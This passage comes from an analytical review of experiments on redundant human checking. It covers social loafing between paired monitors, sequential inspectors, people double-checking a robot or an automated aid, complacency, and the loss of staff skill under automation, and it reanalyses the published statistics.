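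Cymek and colleagues made that missing comparison. They recruited 36 people with no experience of the task, all but one of them students. Each worked for about 48 minutes without a break and saw 144 chambers. The experimenters told participants that the automation was quite reliable but not perfect. In fact they had designed it never to fail, so that participants would come to trust it as people trust highly reliable machines.

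Participants working alone fully cross-checked 112.28 chambers on average, while those who believed they had a partner checked 84.56, a quarter fewer. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but its size is uncertain because there were so few participants. The data are reasonably compatible with a true difference of roughly 2 to 53 checks (95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic), which would be a loss of effort anywhere from trivial to nearly half.

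The participants' own accounts would not have shown the loss. Those with a partner agreed much less that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, so they had believed what they were told about sharing the task. But the groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, or how well they thought they had performed. Darley and Latané's participants also denied that other listeners influenced them.

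The researchers counted a chamber as checked by a team if at least one partner had opened both readings. By this measure, teams checked 125.00 chambers, about 13 more than people working alone, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18).

| | Chambers fully checked, of 144 | Share | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone (observed) | 112.3 | 78% | 31.7 |
| One person who believes in a partner (observed) | 84.6 | 59% | 59.4 |
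| Two partners together (observed) | 125.0 | 87% | 19.0 |
| Two independent people, each at the solo rate (calculated) | 137.0 | 95% | 7.0 |
| Two independent people, each at the reduced rate (calculated) | 119.5 | 83% | 24.5 |

Two people who kept up the solo rate would have checked about 137 chambers, nearly 25 more than one person. The observed gain was about 13, so loafing removed roughly half of what the second person could have added. Purely self-interested checkers would have given up the whole gain. The teams left 40% fewer chambers unchecked than the lone operators did. According to the break-even formula, each partner would have had to fall to about 76 checks, not 85, before the pair only matched one careful person.

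Working in pairs was inefficient. Two partners together made about 169 full checks, 44 of which duplicated a check by the other. They made 57 more checks than one person working alone but covered only 13 more chambers.

The 125 is also slightly higher than the 119 or so that the formula predicts for two independent people at the reduced rate, so partners skipped the same chamber a little less often than chance would suggest. They could not have arranged this, because they could not talk or see each other's work. The most likely cause is luck in who sat beside whom. Suppose half of the participants check everything and the other half check only 20%, which gives an average of 60%, close to the observed rate. If every diligent person sits beside a lax one, all the teams check everything. If diligent people sit together and lax people sit together, half of the teams check everything and the other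 half check 36%, an average of 68%. Participants did differ widely, since the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 38 checks between people in the same condition. With only nine or so pairs, the seating could easily have moved the team average by several chambers.

### Could the experiment have found a modest gain?

Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can "fully compensate" the gain in reliability from a second person, though in their discussion they say "largely". By using the stronger wording, they treat a non-significant difference as no difference. By the same back-calculation as before, the 95% interval for the team's advantage runs from about 6 fewer checks to 31 more. That range includes both zero and the 25 extra checks the team would have gained without loafing, so the experiment cannot distinguish a useless second checker from a fully effective one.

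A power calculation, which estimates how often an experiment of a given size would detect a true effect, supports the same caution. An experiment this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four if a team's true advantage were 13 checks, and only about three times in four even if it were the full 25.

The analysis probably counted each team's score twice, once for each partner. If so, the experiment contained less information about teams than the significance test assumed, and the true interval is wider still. The test has 34 error degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many separate scores the researchers compared. Eighteen lone operators and eighteen team scores would produce 34. But eighteen people form only nine pairs, and eighteen lone operators and nine team scores would produce 25. Cymek and colleagues do not explain the number, and this reading assumes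 that they split the participants evenly.

None of this weakens the finding that individuals checked less when they believed they had a partner. The comparison with people who worked alone rests on 36 separate scores and agrees with the two earlier Berlin studies. The doubt is about whether four eyes see more than two, the claim in the paper's title. On these data, two people probably do see more than one, but by less than an organisation would hope, and the size of the gain is unknown.

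### How the gap opened

People who believed they had a partner fell further behind people working alone as the session went on. Cymek and colleagues divided the 144 chambers into 12 blocks of about four minutes. People working alone checked slightly more in later blocks, perhaps because practice made the other two jobs easier, while people who believed they had a partner checked slightly less. Teams clearly outperformed individuals in the first two blocks, but their advantage nearly vanished after that, except in one later block.

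Declining vigilance and learned trust in the machine cannot fully explain this, because both should also have affected the people working alone. The difference must involve the supposed partner. Participants were probably not learning how far they could rely on the partner, because they never received any information about the partner's work. Perhaps a check seems less worthwhile as the run of correct diagnoses continues, and people with a partner act on that feeling sooner because they think someone else is also looking.

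The session lasted 48 minutes, so it is unknown whether the gap would keep growing over an eight-hour shift. Cymek and colleagues recommended testing longer periods.

It is also unclear what the partners did with the time they saved. Someone who skips a chamber can spend those seconds on the coolant or the chemical orders, which is sensible if the partner has already checked the chamber. The researchers recorded performance on these other two jobs but did not report it. Those results would show whether the partners were working less or had moved their effort to the jobs only they were doing.

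The researchers credited participants with a full cross-check if they opened both readings, whether or not they would have recognised a contradiction. If people sometimes misread what they open, this scoring undervalues duplicate checks, because the second person may notice what the first missed. The 44 duplicated checks would then not have been entirely wasted.

### The effect of expecting individual feedback

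Cymek's next study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures, so it measured detection as well as effort. In two experiments, participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system among other tasks, either alone or with a team partner. Some participants with a partner learned that only the team's performance would be evaluated, as in the 2016 study. The others expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

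Paired participants who did not expect individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. When Cymek combined the two partners' results, the team did no better than one person. Paired participants who expected individual feedback made about as many cross-checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

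The 25% loss means that slackening reduced detection, which the 2016 experiment could not show. But it does not by itself explain why the team had no advantage. By the break-even formula, a 25% loss cancels the gain from a second independent checker only if a careful person catches about 89% of failures. If a careful person catches 70%, two independent partners who each catch a quarter fewer still catch 77% between them. So either the people working alone caught nearly nine failures in ten, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the teams had a modest advantage that the experiments were too small to confirm.

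The feedback result helps to separate the explanations for loafing. Participants expected to receive their results only after the work was over, so the expectation of feedback alone made the difference. Participants in both feedback groups had a partner who could catch what they missed, so those who cared only about whether failures got through would have had the same reason to slacken in either group. People evidently also cared about how their own record would look, as the collective effort model predicts when someone can evaluate an individual's contribution. Individual feedback is therefore a promising design choice for organisations that use parallel checks.

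Partners who expect feedback may still be loafing even if they check as much as a lone operator who expects none. People working alone might also check more if they expected to see their results, and the fair comparison would then be with a lone operator who also expects feedback.

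## One inspector after another

In the Berlin control room, both partners watched the same automation at the same time, and neither could see what the other had done. When inspectors work in sequence, the first knows that someone will check the same items later, while the second knows that someone already has and, in a nonblinded check, also sees the first inspector's result.

The collective effort model predicts different behaviour in blinded and nonblinded checks. When the check is blinded and only the joint result counts, nobody can tell who missed what, so both inspectors have the same reasons to slacken. When it is nonblinded, the second inspector can judge the first one's work, which should keep the first one careful. But the second inspector also learns how good the first one is. If every mark on the first hundred images is correct, another full search looks almost pointless, so the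 model predicts that the second inspector will search less.

### Quality control alongside other work

In *Sequential human redundancy*, Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments on chemical production. Participants did three jobs in parallel, including a quality check that they did alone, as first inspector, or as second inspector. In the blinded experiment, second inspectors did not see the first inspector's ratings. In the nonblinded experiment, they received ratings that seemed to come from a very reliable partner.

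According to Cymek's 2024 summary of these results, neither inspector loafed in the blinded experiment, although the researchers had expected both to. In the nonblinded experiment, first inspectors worked as hard as people working alone, but second inspectors verified much less, an effect she calls very large. The groups' defect detection rates differed in line with their effort. The second inspectors did not put the saved effort into the parallel job that only they were doing, so they were not moving it to where it was needed more.

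In both experiments, pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone. Because the first inspectors kept up their effort, a lax second inspector could only add to what they had found, though not by much.

### A search for letters in simulated mammograms

Radiologists and baggage screeners usually search images without doing another task at the same time. Cymek therefore ran two more experiments, one blinded and one nonblinded, in which participants had only one task. They searched grey, noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which stood for a tumour. The letter F stood for harmless structures that look similar. The images were blurred, and moving the mouse over them sharpened a small rectangle around the pointer, so the computer could record how much of each image a person had uncovered and how long the search took. Cymek needed both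 measures because people can save effort either by sweeping quickly over the whole image or by searching only part of it carefully.

Participants saw four images at a time. The frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, which allowed nine seconds per image, but participants could keep searching for as long as they liked. Cymek asked them to find as many targets as possible while keeping the pink frames to a minimum. Everyone saw the same 320 images in the same order, in four blocks of 80. Only 32 images contained targets, with 36 targets in total and nine in each block.

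As in the 2016 control-room experiment, participants did not actually work in pairs. To make the pairing believable, Cymek had second inspectors wait about eight minutes, supposedly while their partner finished the first batch. She counted a target as found by the pair if either person had marked it.

### Blinded: no sign of loafing

In the blinded experiment, 20 people inspected alone, 19 worked as first inspectors and 21 as second inspectors. Cymek told those in pairs that their partner would not see their marks and that only the team's combined result would count.

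All three groups uncovered between 87% and 90% of the image area. Solo inspectors spent 7.95 seconds on an image and the two members of a pair spent 15.31 seconds between them, so each member of a pair searched for about as long as someone working alone. Everyone sped up by a similar amount over the session, from 8.80 seconds an image in the first block to 6.91 in the last.

Solo inspectors found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets in a block, while first inspectors found 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10. These differences could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14), but they are the opposite of what loafing would produce. Each pair together found an average of 6.38 targets, or 71%, compared with 40% for people working alone.

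Cymek notes that the pairs did slightly better than two independent solo inspectors would have done. Two independent checkers who each find 40% of targets find about 64% together. The pairs beat that figure because their members had higher individual scores. Two independent people with the scores of the first and second inspectors would have found about 6.5 targets a block, slightly more than the 6.38 the pairs found. Under Yang and Park's formula, this gap corresponds to about 7% dependence, close to THERP's low level. This rough estimate suggests that two strangers who search the same images separately can come close to independence. Some dependence is likely because some targets are harder for everyone to see.

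Each inspector in a pair could have done much worse before the second inspection became useless. If one careful person finds 40% of the targets, two people who each find about 22% will together find as many, so each person's detection rate could fall by about 44%.

The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.00 over the whole experiment against 1.60 for people working alone (*p* = 0.035). Most were marks on random noise, not on an F. Both numbers are small partly because Cymek excluded people who marked something in more than 20% of the images that contained no letter, which removed two people from this experiment and five from the next. Over the session, a pair found about 11 more targets than a solo inspector and raised 1.4 more false alarms. If targets were 25 times rarer and people searched in the same way, a pair would find about one extra target for every three extra false alarms.

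### Nonblinded: a partner who never erred, until the last block

The second experiment had 19 people in each group after exclusions. Cymek told first inspectors that their marks would go to their partner. Second inspectors saw red squares around suspicious spots and could remove any they disagreed with.

The squares came from a scripted partner, which marked every target and nothing else in the first three blocks. In the fourth block it marked nothing, as a good colleague might after becoming tired or distracted, so the second inspectors had nine targets left to find.

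| | Solo inspectors | First inspectors | Second inspectors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image area uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Targets found in block 4, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms over 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on an image than first inspectors (*p* = 0.007). But they spent only 8% less time than people working alone, a difference that was not significant, so the experiment did not establish that they loafed. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors spent 17% more time than solo inspectors, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.072). Cymek suggests that people may work harder when they know a partner will see their marks.

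Second inspectors' time per image stayed roughly constant, while solo and first inspectors sped up. She had expected second inspectors to slacken gradually as they came to trust their partner, but they seem to have settled into a quick pace early on. In the 2016 experiment, by contrast, the gap between people with and without a partner opened gradually.

Second inspectors raised far fewer false alarms than first inspectors (*p* = 0.004) or solo inspectors (*p* = 0.015). They probably required stronger evidence before adding a mark because they had seen a partner mark every real target and no false ones. First inspectors marked doubtful spots most freely, though not significantly more than solo inspectors. They may have relied on the second inspector to remove their mistakes.

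The questionnaire gave only a faint hint of this. All three groups averaged 5.89 out of 7 when asked whether they had put maximum effort into the search. Second inspectors agreed less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 versus 6.12). Cymek takes this as a sign that second inspectors consciously chose a quicker check, but the difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.051) even on the more lenient one-sided test.

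### What groups of 20 can detect

Cymek chose her sample sizes to detect large differences between groups. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations. The average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's review was 0.44, which an experiment of this size would detect only about one time in four. A non-significant result is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence against moderate loafing.

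In the nonblinded experiment, the published means and test statistics give a 95% interval for the second inspectors' time per image that runs from about 1.8 seconds less than solo inspectors to 0.6 seconds more. The lower end is a 23% reduction, larger than the 18% by which shouters reduced their effort when they imagined one companion. Second inspectors may have loafed about as much as the shouters did, or not at all.

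The blinded experiment provides clearer evidence about detection. The interval for second inspectors runs from about 10% fewer targets found than by solo inspectors to almost 40% more, and the lower end of the interval for first inspectors is no loss. A 25% loss, as in Cymek's 2018 study of parallel monitoring, would be hard to reconcile with these data.

The data from the block in which the scripted partner lapsed are much less informative. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets and solo inspectors 3.21, but with so few targets per person and widely varying individual scores, the estimate is imprecise. The interval for second inspectors runs from about half as many targets as solo inspectors found to about 40% more, so the danger posed by a trusted colleague's lapse is still largely unmeasured.

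This lapse was also unusually easy to notice, because several images in each earlier block had carried marks and now 80 in a row had none. The second inspectors uncovered slightly more of each image in this last block, while the other groups uncovered less, and Cymek thinks the missing marks are the likely reason. A colleague who misses one target in three still marks the others, so the second inspector gets no such warning.

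### Why second inspectors slackened more in 2022

Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's findings cut their effort sharply in the 2022 study but only slightly, if at all, in the 2024 one. Cymek suggests that workload explains the difference. Participants in 2022 had two other jobs to do, and people with only one task have less reason to save effort. She cites a study in which people handed more of a demanding task to an algorithm when their workload was heavier.

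This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. If the participants in 2022 had been short of time for the parallel job, one would expect them to have put more effort into it when they checked less, but they did not. They may instead have saved the effort because the session was tiring. Cymek proposes an experiment in which people do the same inspection with and without parallel tasks.

The studies also differed in how a second inspector could verify a finding. In 2022 the partner's alert indicated only that a chemical was deficient, so a second inspector had to go through all the readings to confirm it. In 2024 a square marked the location, so a second inspector could check that spot and skim the rest. Cymek had expected local marks to make loafing worse, but there was less loafing in 2024. The marks therefore cannot explain the difference between the studies, though they may have hidden part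 of the effect of workload.

The coloured frame is another possible cause. It gave everyone the same visible target of nine seconds an image, and people who pace themselves by a common signal will differ less from one another. But participants averaged less than nine seconds, so they could have worked faster or slower, and first inspectors did take longer than second inspectors.

### Reliable and unreliable predecessors

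In both nonblinded experiments the scripted partner was excellent. The oldest of these studies on sequential checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), varied how good the partner seemed to be. Students did a routine task, checking academic transcripts. According to Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, the researchers planted 12 errors, and participants worked either alone or with a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a student and a faculty member. The others worked before or after the participant. Conte and Jacobs also varied whether anyone could identify the participant's own contribution.

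According to Cymek's summary, participants spent less time on the documents and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable checker, but did not reduce their effort when they followed a less reliable one. Both the collective effort model and the calculation for the self-interested checker predict this pattern.

Conte and Jacobs attribute their results to accountability, which raised both accuracy and the time people spent. They found that working in a redundant system could strengthen or weaken accountability, depending on the status of the other people in it. This complicates the comparison, because a professor differs from a fellow student in more than reliability. A student may trust the professor's check and also worry about what the professor thinks of her own.

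### Ultrasonic inspection of copper

Bertović ran two experiments on non-destructive testing, which means looking for flaws in a component without cutting it open. The participants had some training in inspection, and the components she was concerned with were the copper canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. Only a few canisters a year will need sealing, so there will be few inspectors and they will probably know one another, which makes it hard to keep two checks independent.

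Participants examined 20 ultrasonic images that contained 37 indications, patches of colour that may show a defect. They had to find each one and measure its size. Most of the participants were trainees in non-destructive testing, and the rest were researchers or trainers.

The first experiment was about the first inspector. Each of 29 people did the task twice, once alone and once after being told that a partner would repeat it. Their detection and sizing did not differ significantly. On average they missed one indication both times, and they measured five indications wrongly when alone and six when they expected a partner. Bertović points out that the same people did both versions within a short session and may have worked the same way twice. The detection task was also easy enough that people trying less hard might still have found nearly everything, and she did not measure effort directly.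 The result is therefore only weak evidence for Cymek's finding that first inspectors keep up their performance.

In the second experiment, 55 people acted as checkers and received a report and marked-up images from a supposed first inspector. Bertović told about half of them that this inspector had many years of experience, and expected this group to agree with more of his mistakes. The report contained three missed indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms.

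The inspector's reputation made no detectable difference. By the end, only five people thought he had done better than they had. Bertović concluded that the errors participants could see for themselves outweighed what she had told them about him. She had planned nine errors and discovered only afterwards that there were 13, so about a third of the supposed expert's report was wrong. (Cymek says that this inspector detected only 66% of the flaws. In Bertović's own account he found about 92% of them but measured many wrongly, so the lower figure probably reflects errors of every kind.)

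Together with the transcript study, this suggests that a colleague's reputation affects effort mainly while nothing contradicts it. If so, second inspectors are most likely to slacken when a colleague is reliable nearly all the time, because they will rarely see a mistake. Such a colleague also leaves few errors behind, so the reduced effort usually does little harm. It does more harm if the colleague has a weak spot that nobody has noticed.

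Bertović argued that her checkers had worked harder to make up for a poor partner, as social compensation theory predicts. Their final results contained fewer misses and false alarms than the report they had received. But a competent checker improves a faulty report even with ordinary effort. To show compensation, she would have needed a group that inspected the same images without a partner, which she acknowledges she did not have.

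The checkers did not reduce the number of sizing errors. A checker can often spot a missing or spurious mark by glancing at the image, but can find a wrong size only by measuring the indication again. The checkers may have skimped on this more laborious work, or they may have re-measured and made errors of their own. A record of how many indications each checker re-measured would have shown which explanation was right.

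### Should the second inspector see the first one's findings?

Neither blinded nor nonblinded checks clearly did better in Cymek's 2024 experiments. In the fourth block, the blinded pairs found 70% of the targets and the nonblinded pairs 67%. Both covered about 98% of the image area. She suggests that extra effort by first inspectors in the nonblinded experiment offset a slight drop in effort among second inspectors.

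The comparison has two weaknesses. She recruited the participants for the two experiments separately instead of assigning people at random to one kind of check or the other, so a modest difference between the checks could easily have gone unnoticed. The nonblinded pairs were also artificial, because no second inspector saw a real first inspector's marks. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, while the second inspectors saw a partner who found all of them and then, in the last block, none.

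This matters most for false alarms, because in a real nonblinded check the second inspector can delete a colleague's mistaken marks. That is one of the main reasons for showing the marks. The script contained no mistaken marks, so the second inspectors had none to delete. The pairs' 4.28 false alarms are therefore essentially the first inspectors' false alarms plus the second inspectors'. A real second inspector might have removed some of them, but might also have removed correct marks.

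In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked collaboratively. Participants were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it, and interruptions made no detectable difference. Collaborative checking differs from a nonblinded sequential check because partners can talk and persuade each other as well as see each other's answers. The accuracy scores cannot distinguish reduced effort from shared mistakes.

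None of these experiments tested a cheaper alternative to a second person or an automated check, which is to give one inspector more time. Cymek's pairs spent about 16 seconds on each image between them, but she compared them with solo inspectors who spent about eight. Under the exponential law of search, one person who takes twice as long finds as many targets as two independent people at the original speed, about 64% in the blinded experiment. The pairs found 71%, but only because their members had scored higher individually than the solo inspectors, possibly by luck. A second person would help more than extra time if the two inspectors tend to miss different targets, or if one person tires over a longer session. Cymek thinks her participants would have found more targets under less time pressure.

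Cymek recommends nonblinded checks only for training new screeners. A trainee who follows a fairly good but imperfect inspector sees many correctly marked targets and finds some the inspector missed, so the trainee learns early that the second inspection is worth doing. Cymek has not tested this, but it fits the finding that checkers keep up their effort when they can see that their predecessor makes mistakes.

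## When the other checker is a machine

Most of the partners in these experiments have been people, real or imagined. Theories of loafing disagree about what to expect when the partner is a machine. People might slacken more, because a machine cannot think badly of them for being lazy, and if it rarely errs, a second check will find little. But it is hard to share blame with a machine, and someone who expects to be blamed alone has a reason to stay careful.

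### A robot that marked circuit boards

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared people who inspected circuit boards alone with people who inspected them after a robot. The 42 participants were students aged 22 to 30 with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Each searched pictures of the same 320 boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. As in Cymek's simulated mammograms, participants uncovered the blurred pictures with the mouse, and the computer recorded the area they searched and how long they spent searching. The boards contained 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks.

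Before starting, all participants watched Panda, an industrial robotic arm, move a webcam over trays of boards and pause above each one. In the team condition, the experimenter told them they would receive Panda's results to double-check, and should add defects it had missed and remove wrong marks to get the best team result. In the alone condition, Panda supposedly inspected a different set of boards, so both groups worked near an active robot. Panda actually inspected nothing, and the marks followed a script. They covered every defect in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last, or 94.8% overall.

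The researchers expected people in the team condition to search less, and to search even less as they learned how good the robot was. They found no sign of either. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, and their search times fell from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. Both groups said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The statistical tests of search time and area uncovered left out the last block, but the groups' average search times were similar in that block too.

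People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects that the robot missed, while people working after the robot found 3.30.

This evidence is borderline. The researchers reported *p* = 0.029, but their test statistic (*Z* = −1.83) gives about 0.07 on a two-sided test. They evidently used a one-sided test, which is usually justified by predicting the direction of the difference, as they had. The means and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval for the loss of 0.1 to 1.8 defects out of five. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one of them about collaborating with robots, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each.

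If the loss is real, it is a 22% fall in detection, close to the 25% Cymek found when people monitored automation in pairs without individual feedback. It had little effect on the total caught here because the robot was so good at finding defects. Provided nobody removed its correct marks, a person and the robot together caught about 94.3 of the 96 defects, or 98%, against 80% for people working alone. A person who stayed as alert as the lone inspectors would have raised that to 99%. The loss is more serious when measured by misses, because about 1.7 defects got past both checkers instead of 0.8.

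The robot's errors were also harder to notice than the scripted partner's abrupt lapse in Cymek's letter search, because the robot kept marking four out of five defects. This may be why the loss appeared in the robot study and not in the letter search, though the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Looking without seeing

The students who followed the robot uncovered as much of each board as the others and spent as long on it, but found fewer defects. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that these students kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered. The researchers take this idea from an earlier Berlin study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012).

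Participants in that study looked after a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named the cause, and participants could check the diagnosis against the underlying readings before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair they took over, while 14 students worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly.

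Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong, which is ordinary complacency. The other 11 had opened all of those readings.

Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent as long per reading as they had when the aid was right, which suggests that they did not register the contradiction.

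The second experiment tested this more directly with 88 students. As soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four misremembered a reading.

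The direct evidence for looking without seeing therefore comes from four people, supported by the timing data from the first experiment. It still casts doubt on how the other experiments measured effort. If some participants in the Berlin control room opened the readings out of habit and took nothing in, click counts understate how much attention people withdrew.

### Partner or tool?

The lapse beside the robot may be ordinary complacency rather than an effect of teamwork. The 2012 study supports this reading, because its participants looked without taking in what they saw even though their aid was a diagnostic program and not a teammate with a share of the work. Their experience with the aid also mattered. Nine of the 44 students who had never known it to fail accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start. Panda had been perfect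 for 240 boards before its first miss, which is the kind of record that produces complacency.

In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) report experiments in which 239 people made decisions in a criminal justice setting with advice from an AI system. They tried to induce "algorithmic loafing" by showing people a series of correct decisions, and those people did badly when the system then erred. Experimenters also use a run of correct decisions to induce complacency, so the result could be described as either loafing or complacency.

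Some evidence suggests that people respond to a machine partner much as they do to a human one. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo et al. (2020) asked people how much control they felt over the outcome of their own successful actions. They felt less control when a robot could also have acted, even though it had not, and a human partner had a similar effect. A passive air pump that influenced the task in the same way did not reduce their sense of control. The study measured how much control people felt, not how hard they tried.

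Only one experiment here compared robot and human partners on a shared task. According to Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with a set number and colour of cotton balls, once alone and once with either a person or a robot. Partners put their bags in a shared box, and participants were told that the experimenters would evaluate them together. In six-minute trials, people filled as many bags with a partner as alone and made no more mistakes. Those who worked with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. The experiment can't show whether a robot causes less loafing than a person, because people showed no measurable loafing with human partners. A few minutes of brisk, countable work may also leave little room to slacken, unlike an hour of searching for rare faults.

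To separate loafing from complacency, an experimenter could show three groups the same boards with the same marks and the same five misses, and change only what participants believe about the marks. The experimenter would tell one group that the marks come from a software tool that assists their inspection, another that they come from a robot teammate that shares responsibility for a joint result, and the third that they come from a human colleague. If the cause is complacency, all three groups should overlook equally many defects, but if it is loafing, the groups with teammates should overlook more than the group with the tool.

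To rule out the low-prevalence effect, another group should work alone on boards without the 91 defects that the robot marked. In the robot experiment, the inspectors working alone had 72 unmarked defects to find in the first three blocks, while those following the robot had none. The lone inspectors therefore had more practice and were more used to finding defects.

Such an experiment would need far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, the average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's review, each group would need about 80 participants, or more than 300 for four groups. It would also need a measure of attention, such as the immediate questions in the 2012 study, because the effect would not have shown up in time and area alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest recording brain activity.

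### Who takes the blame

Diffusion of responsibility may be weaker when the other checker is a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people feel more responsible for a team's failure when their partner is an AI system than when it is a person. In their first study, 302 people imagined approving loans at a bank with either an AI system or a human colleague. They then read that an audit had blamed their team for discriminatory lending, with no indication of who had erred. Each person rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The average was 47.81 for those with an AI partner and 40.81 for those with a human partner.

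The difference is small (0.24 standard deviations, *p* = 0.036), but it recurred in three further studies with about 1,500 people, where the gaps ranged from 9 to 14 points. It also appeared when participants judged an employee other than themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI system as bound by its instructions and so treat the human as the one who could have decided differently. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points in the study that measured it.

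If people who expect more blame also check more carefully, they should slacken less with an AI partner than with a human one. These studies don't show that, because they recorded stated judgements rather than behaviour, a limitation noted in the papers. The participants did no checking and assigned blame after learning of a failure, whereas a checker decides how carefully to look while nothing seems wrong and failure is unlikely.

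The studies also had no group who worked alone. Someone who takes 48% of the blame beside an AI system takes more than someone beside a colleague, but presumably much less than someone working alone. Under the earlier calculation for a self-interested checker, if people behaved as if they bore the cost of an escaped fault in proportion to these scores, moving from 40.81 to 47.81 would reduce the share of faults that escape by about 15%. That share would still be twice as high as for someone who bears the whole cost.

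Feeling responsible may not protect against inattention. The students who checked after Panda agreed that they were responsible for the task about as strongly as those who worked alone, but they found fewer of the defects Panda had missed.

### A better machine and a weaker fallback

Explanations based on loafing or complacency assume that the person could find the fault by trying harder. After years of working with a good machine, the person may no longer be able to. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff gradually lose the ability to detect errors without an automated checker unless the organisation pays for practice and training.

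The model adds up the evidence from three sources:

*d*′² = 0.25 + *K* + *C*

Here *d*′ is a standard measure of how well a checker can tell faulty items from sound ones, and 0 means not at all. The 0.25 is what people can detect without special training, *K* is the staff's skill, and *C* is the automated checker's contribution, which is zero when the checker is out of action. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound items, it detects a share Φ(*d*′ − 1.645) of errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

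With a powerful checker, *C* is 16 and the organisation in the model keeps a skill of only 0.48. The sum is 16.73, so *d*′ is 4.09 and the organisation catches 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the sum falls to 0.73, *d*′ to 0.85 and detection to 21.5%. The table gives the model's output for three checkers of increasing quality. These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs and rates of skill loss, not from observations of real organisations.

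| Automated checker | *C* | Staff skill kept (*K*) | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation lets skill decline because skill adds little to detection while a good checker is working. By the formula, raising *K* from 1 to 2 adds 14 percentage points of detection with no checker, about 9 with the weakest checker and less than 0.2 with the strongest. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against these gains will practise less as its checker improves, and will stop routine practice with the best one.

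The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, and on average they are right to do so. No one is lazy or overconfident. If the automated checker is out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors overall, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. Anyone who needs a minimum level of detection at all times therefore has to require more skill than the managers in this model would keep.

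Retraining staff after the automated checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To remain skilled enough until then, staff must start with 1.37 times the required skill. Accepting more false alarms during an outage also helps. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound items, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5%.

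The main result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. Gan and Gan show that they may not be when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and detection is poor, because each extra piece of evidence then makes the next one more useful. Some tools also need an expert to interpret their output. The model covers outages that everyone notices, whereas nobody announced Panda's misses.

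An observational study of colonoscopy offers indirect real-world evidence. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have lost skill, tried less hard without the AI, or seen different patients, and the observational data can't be used to determine which.

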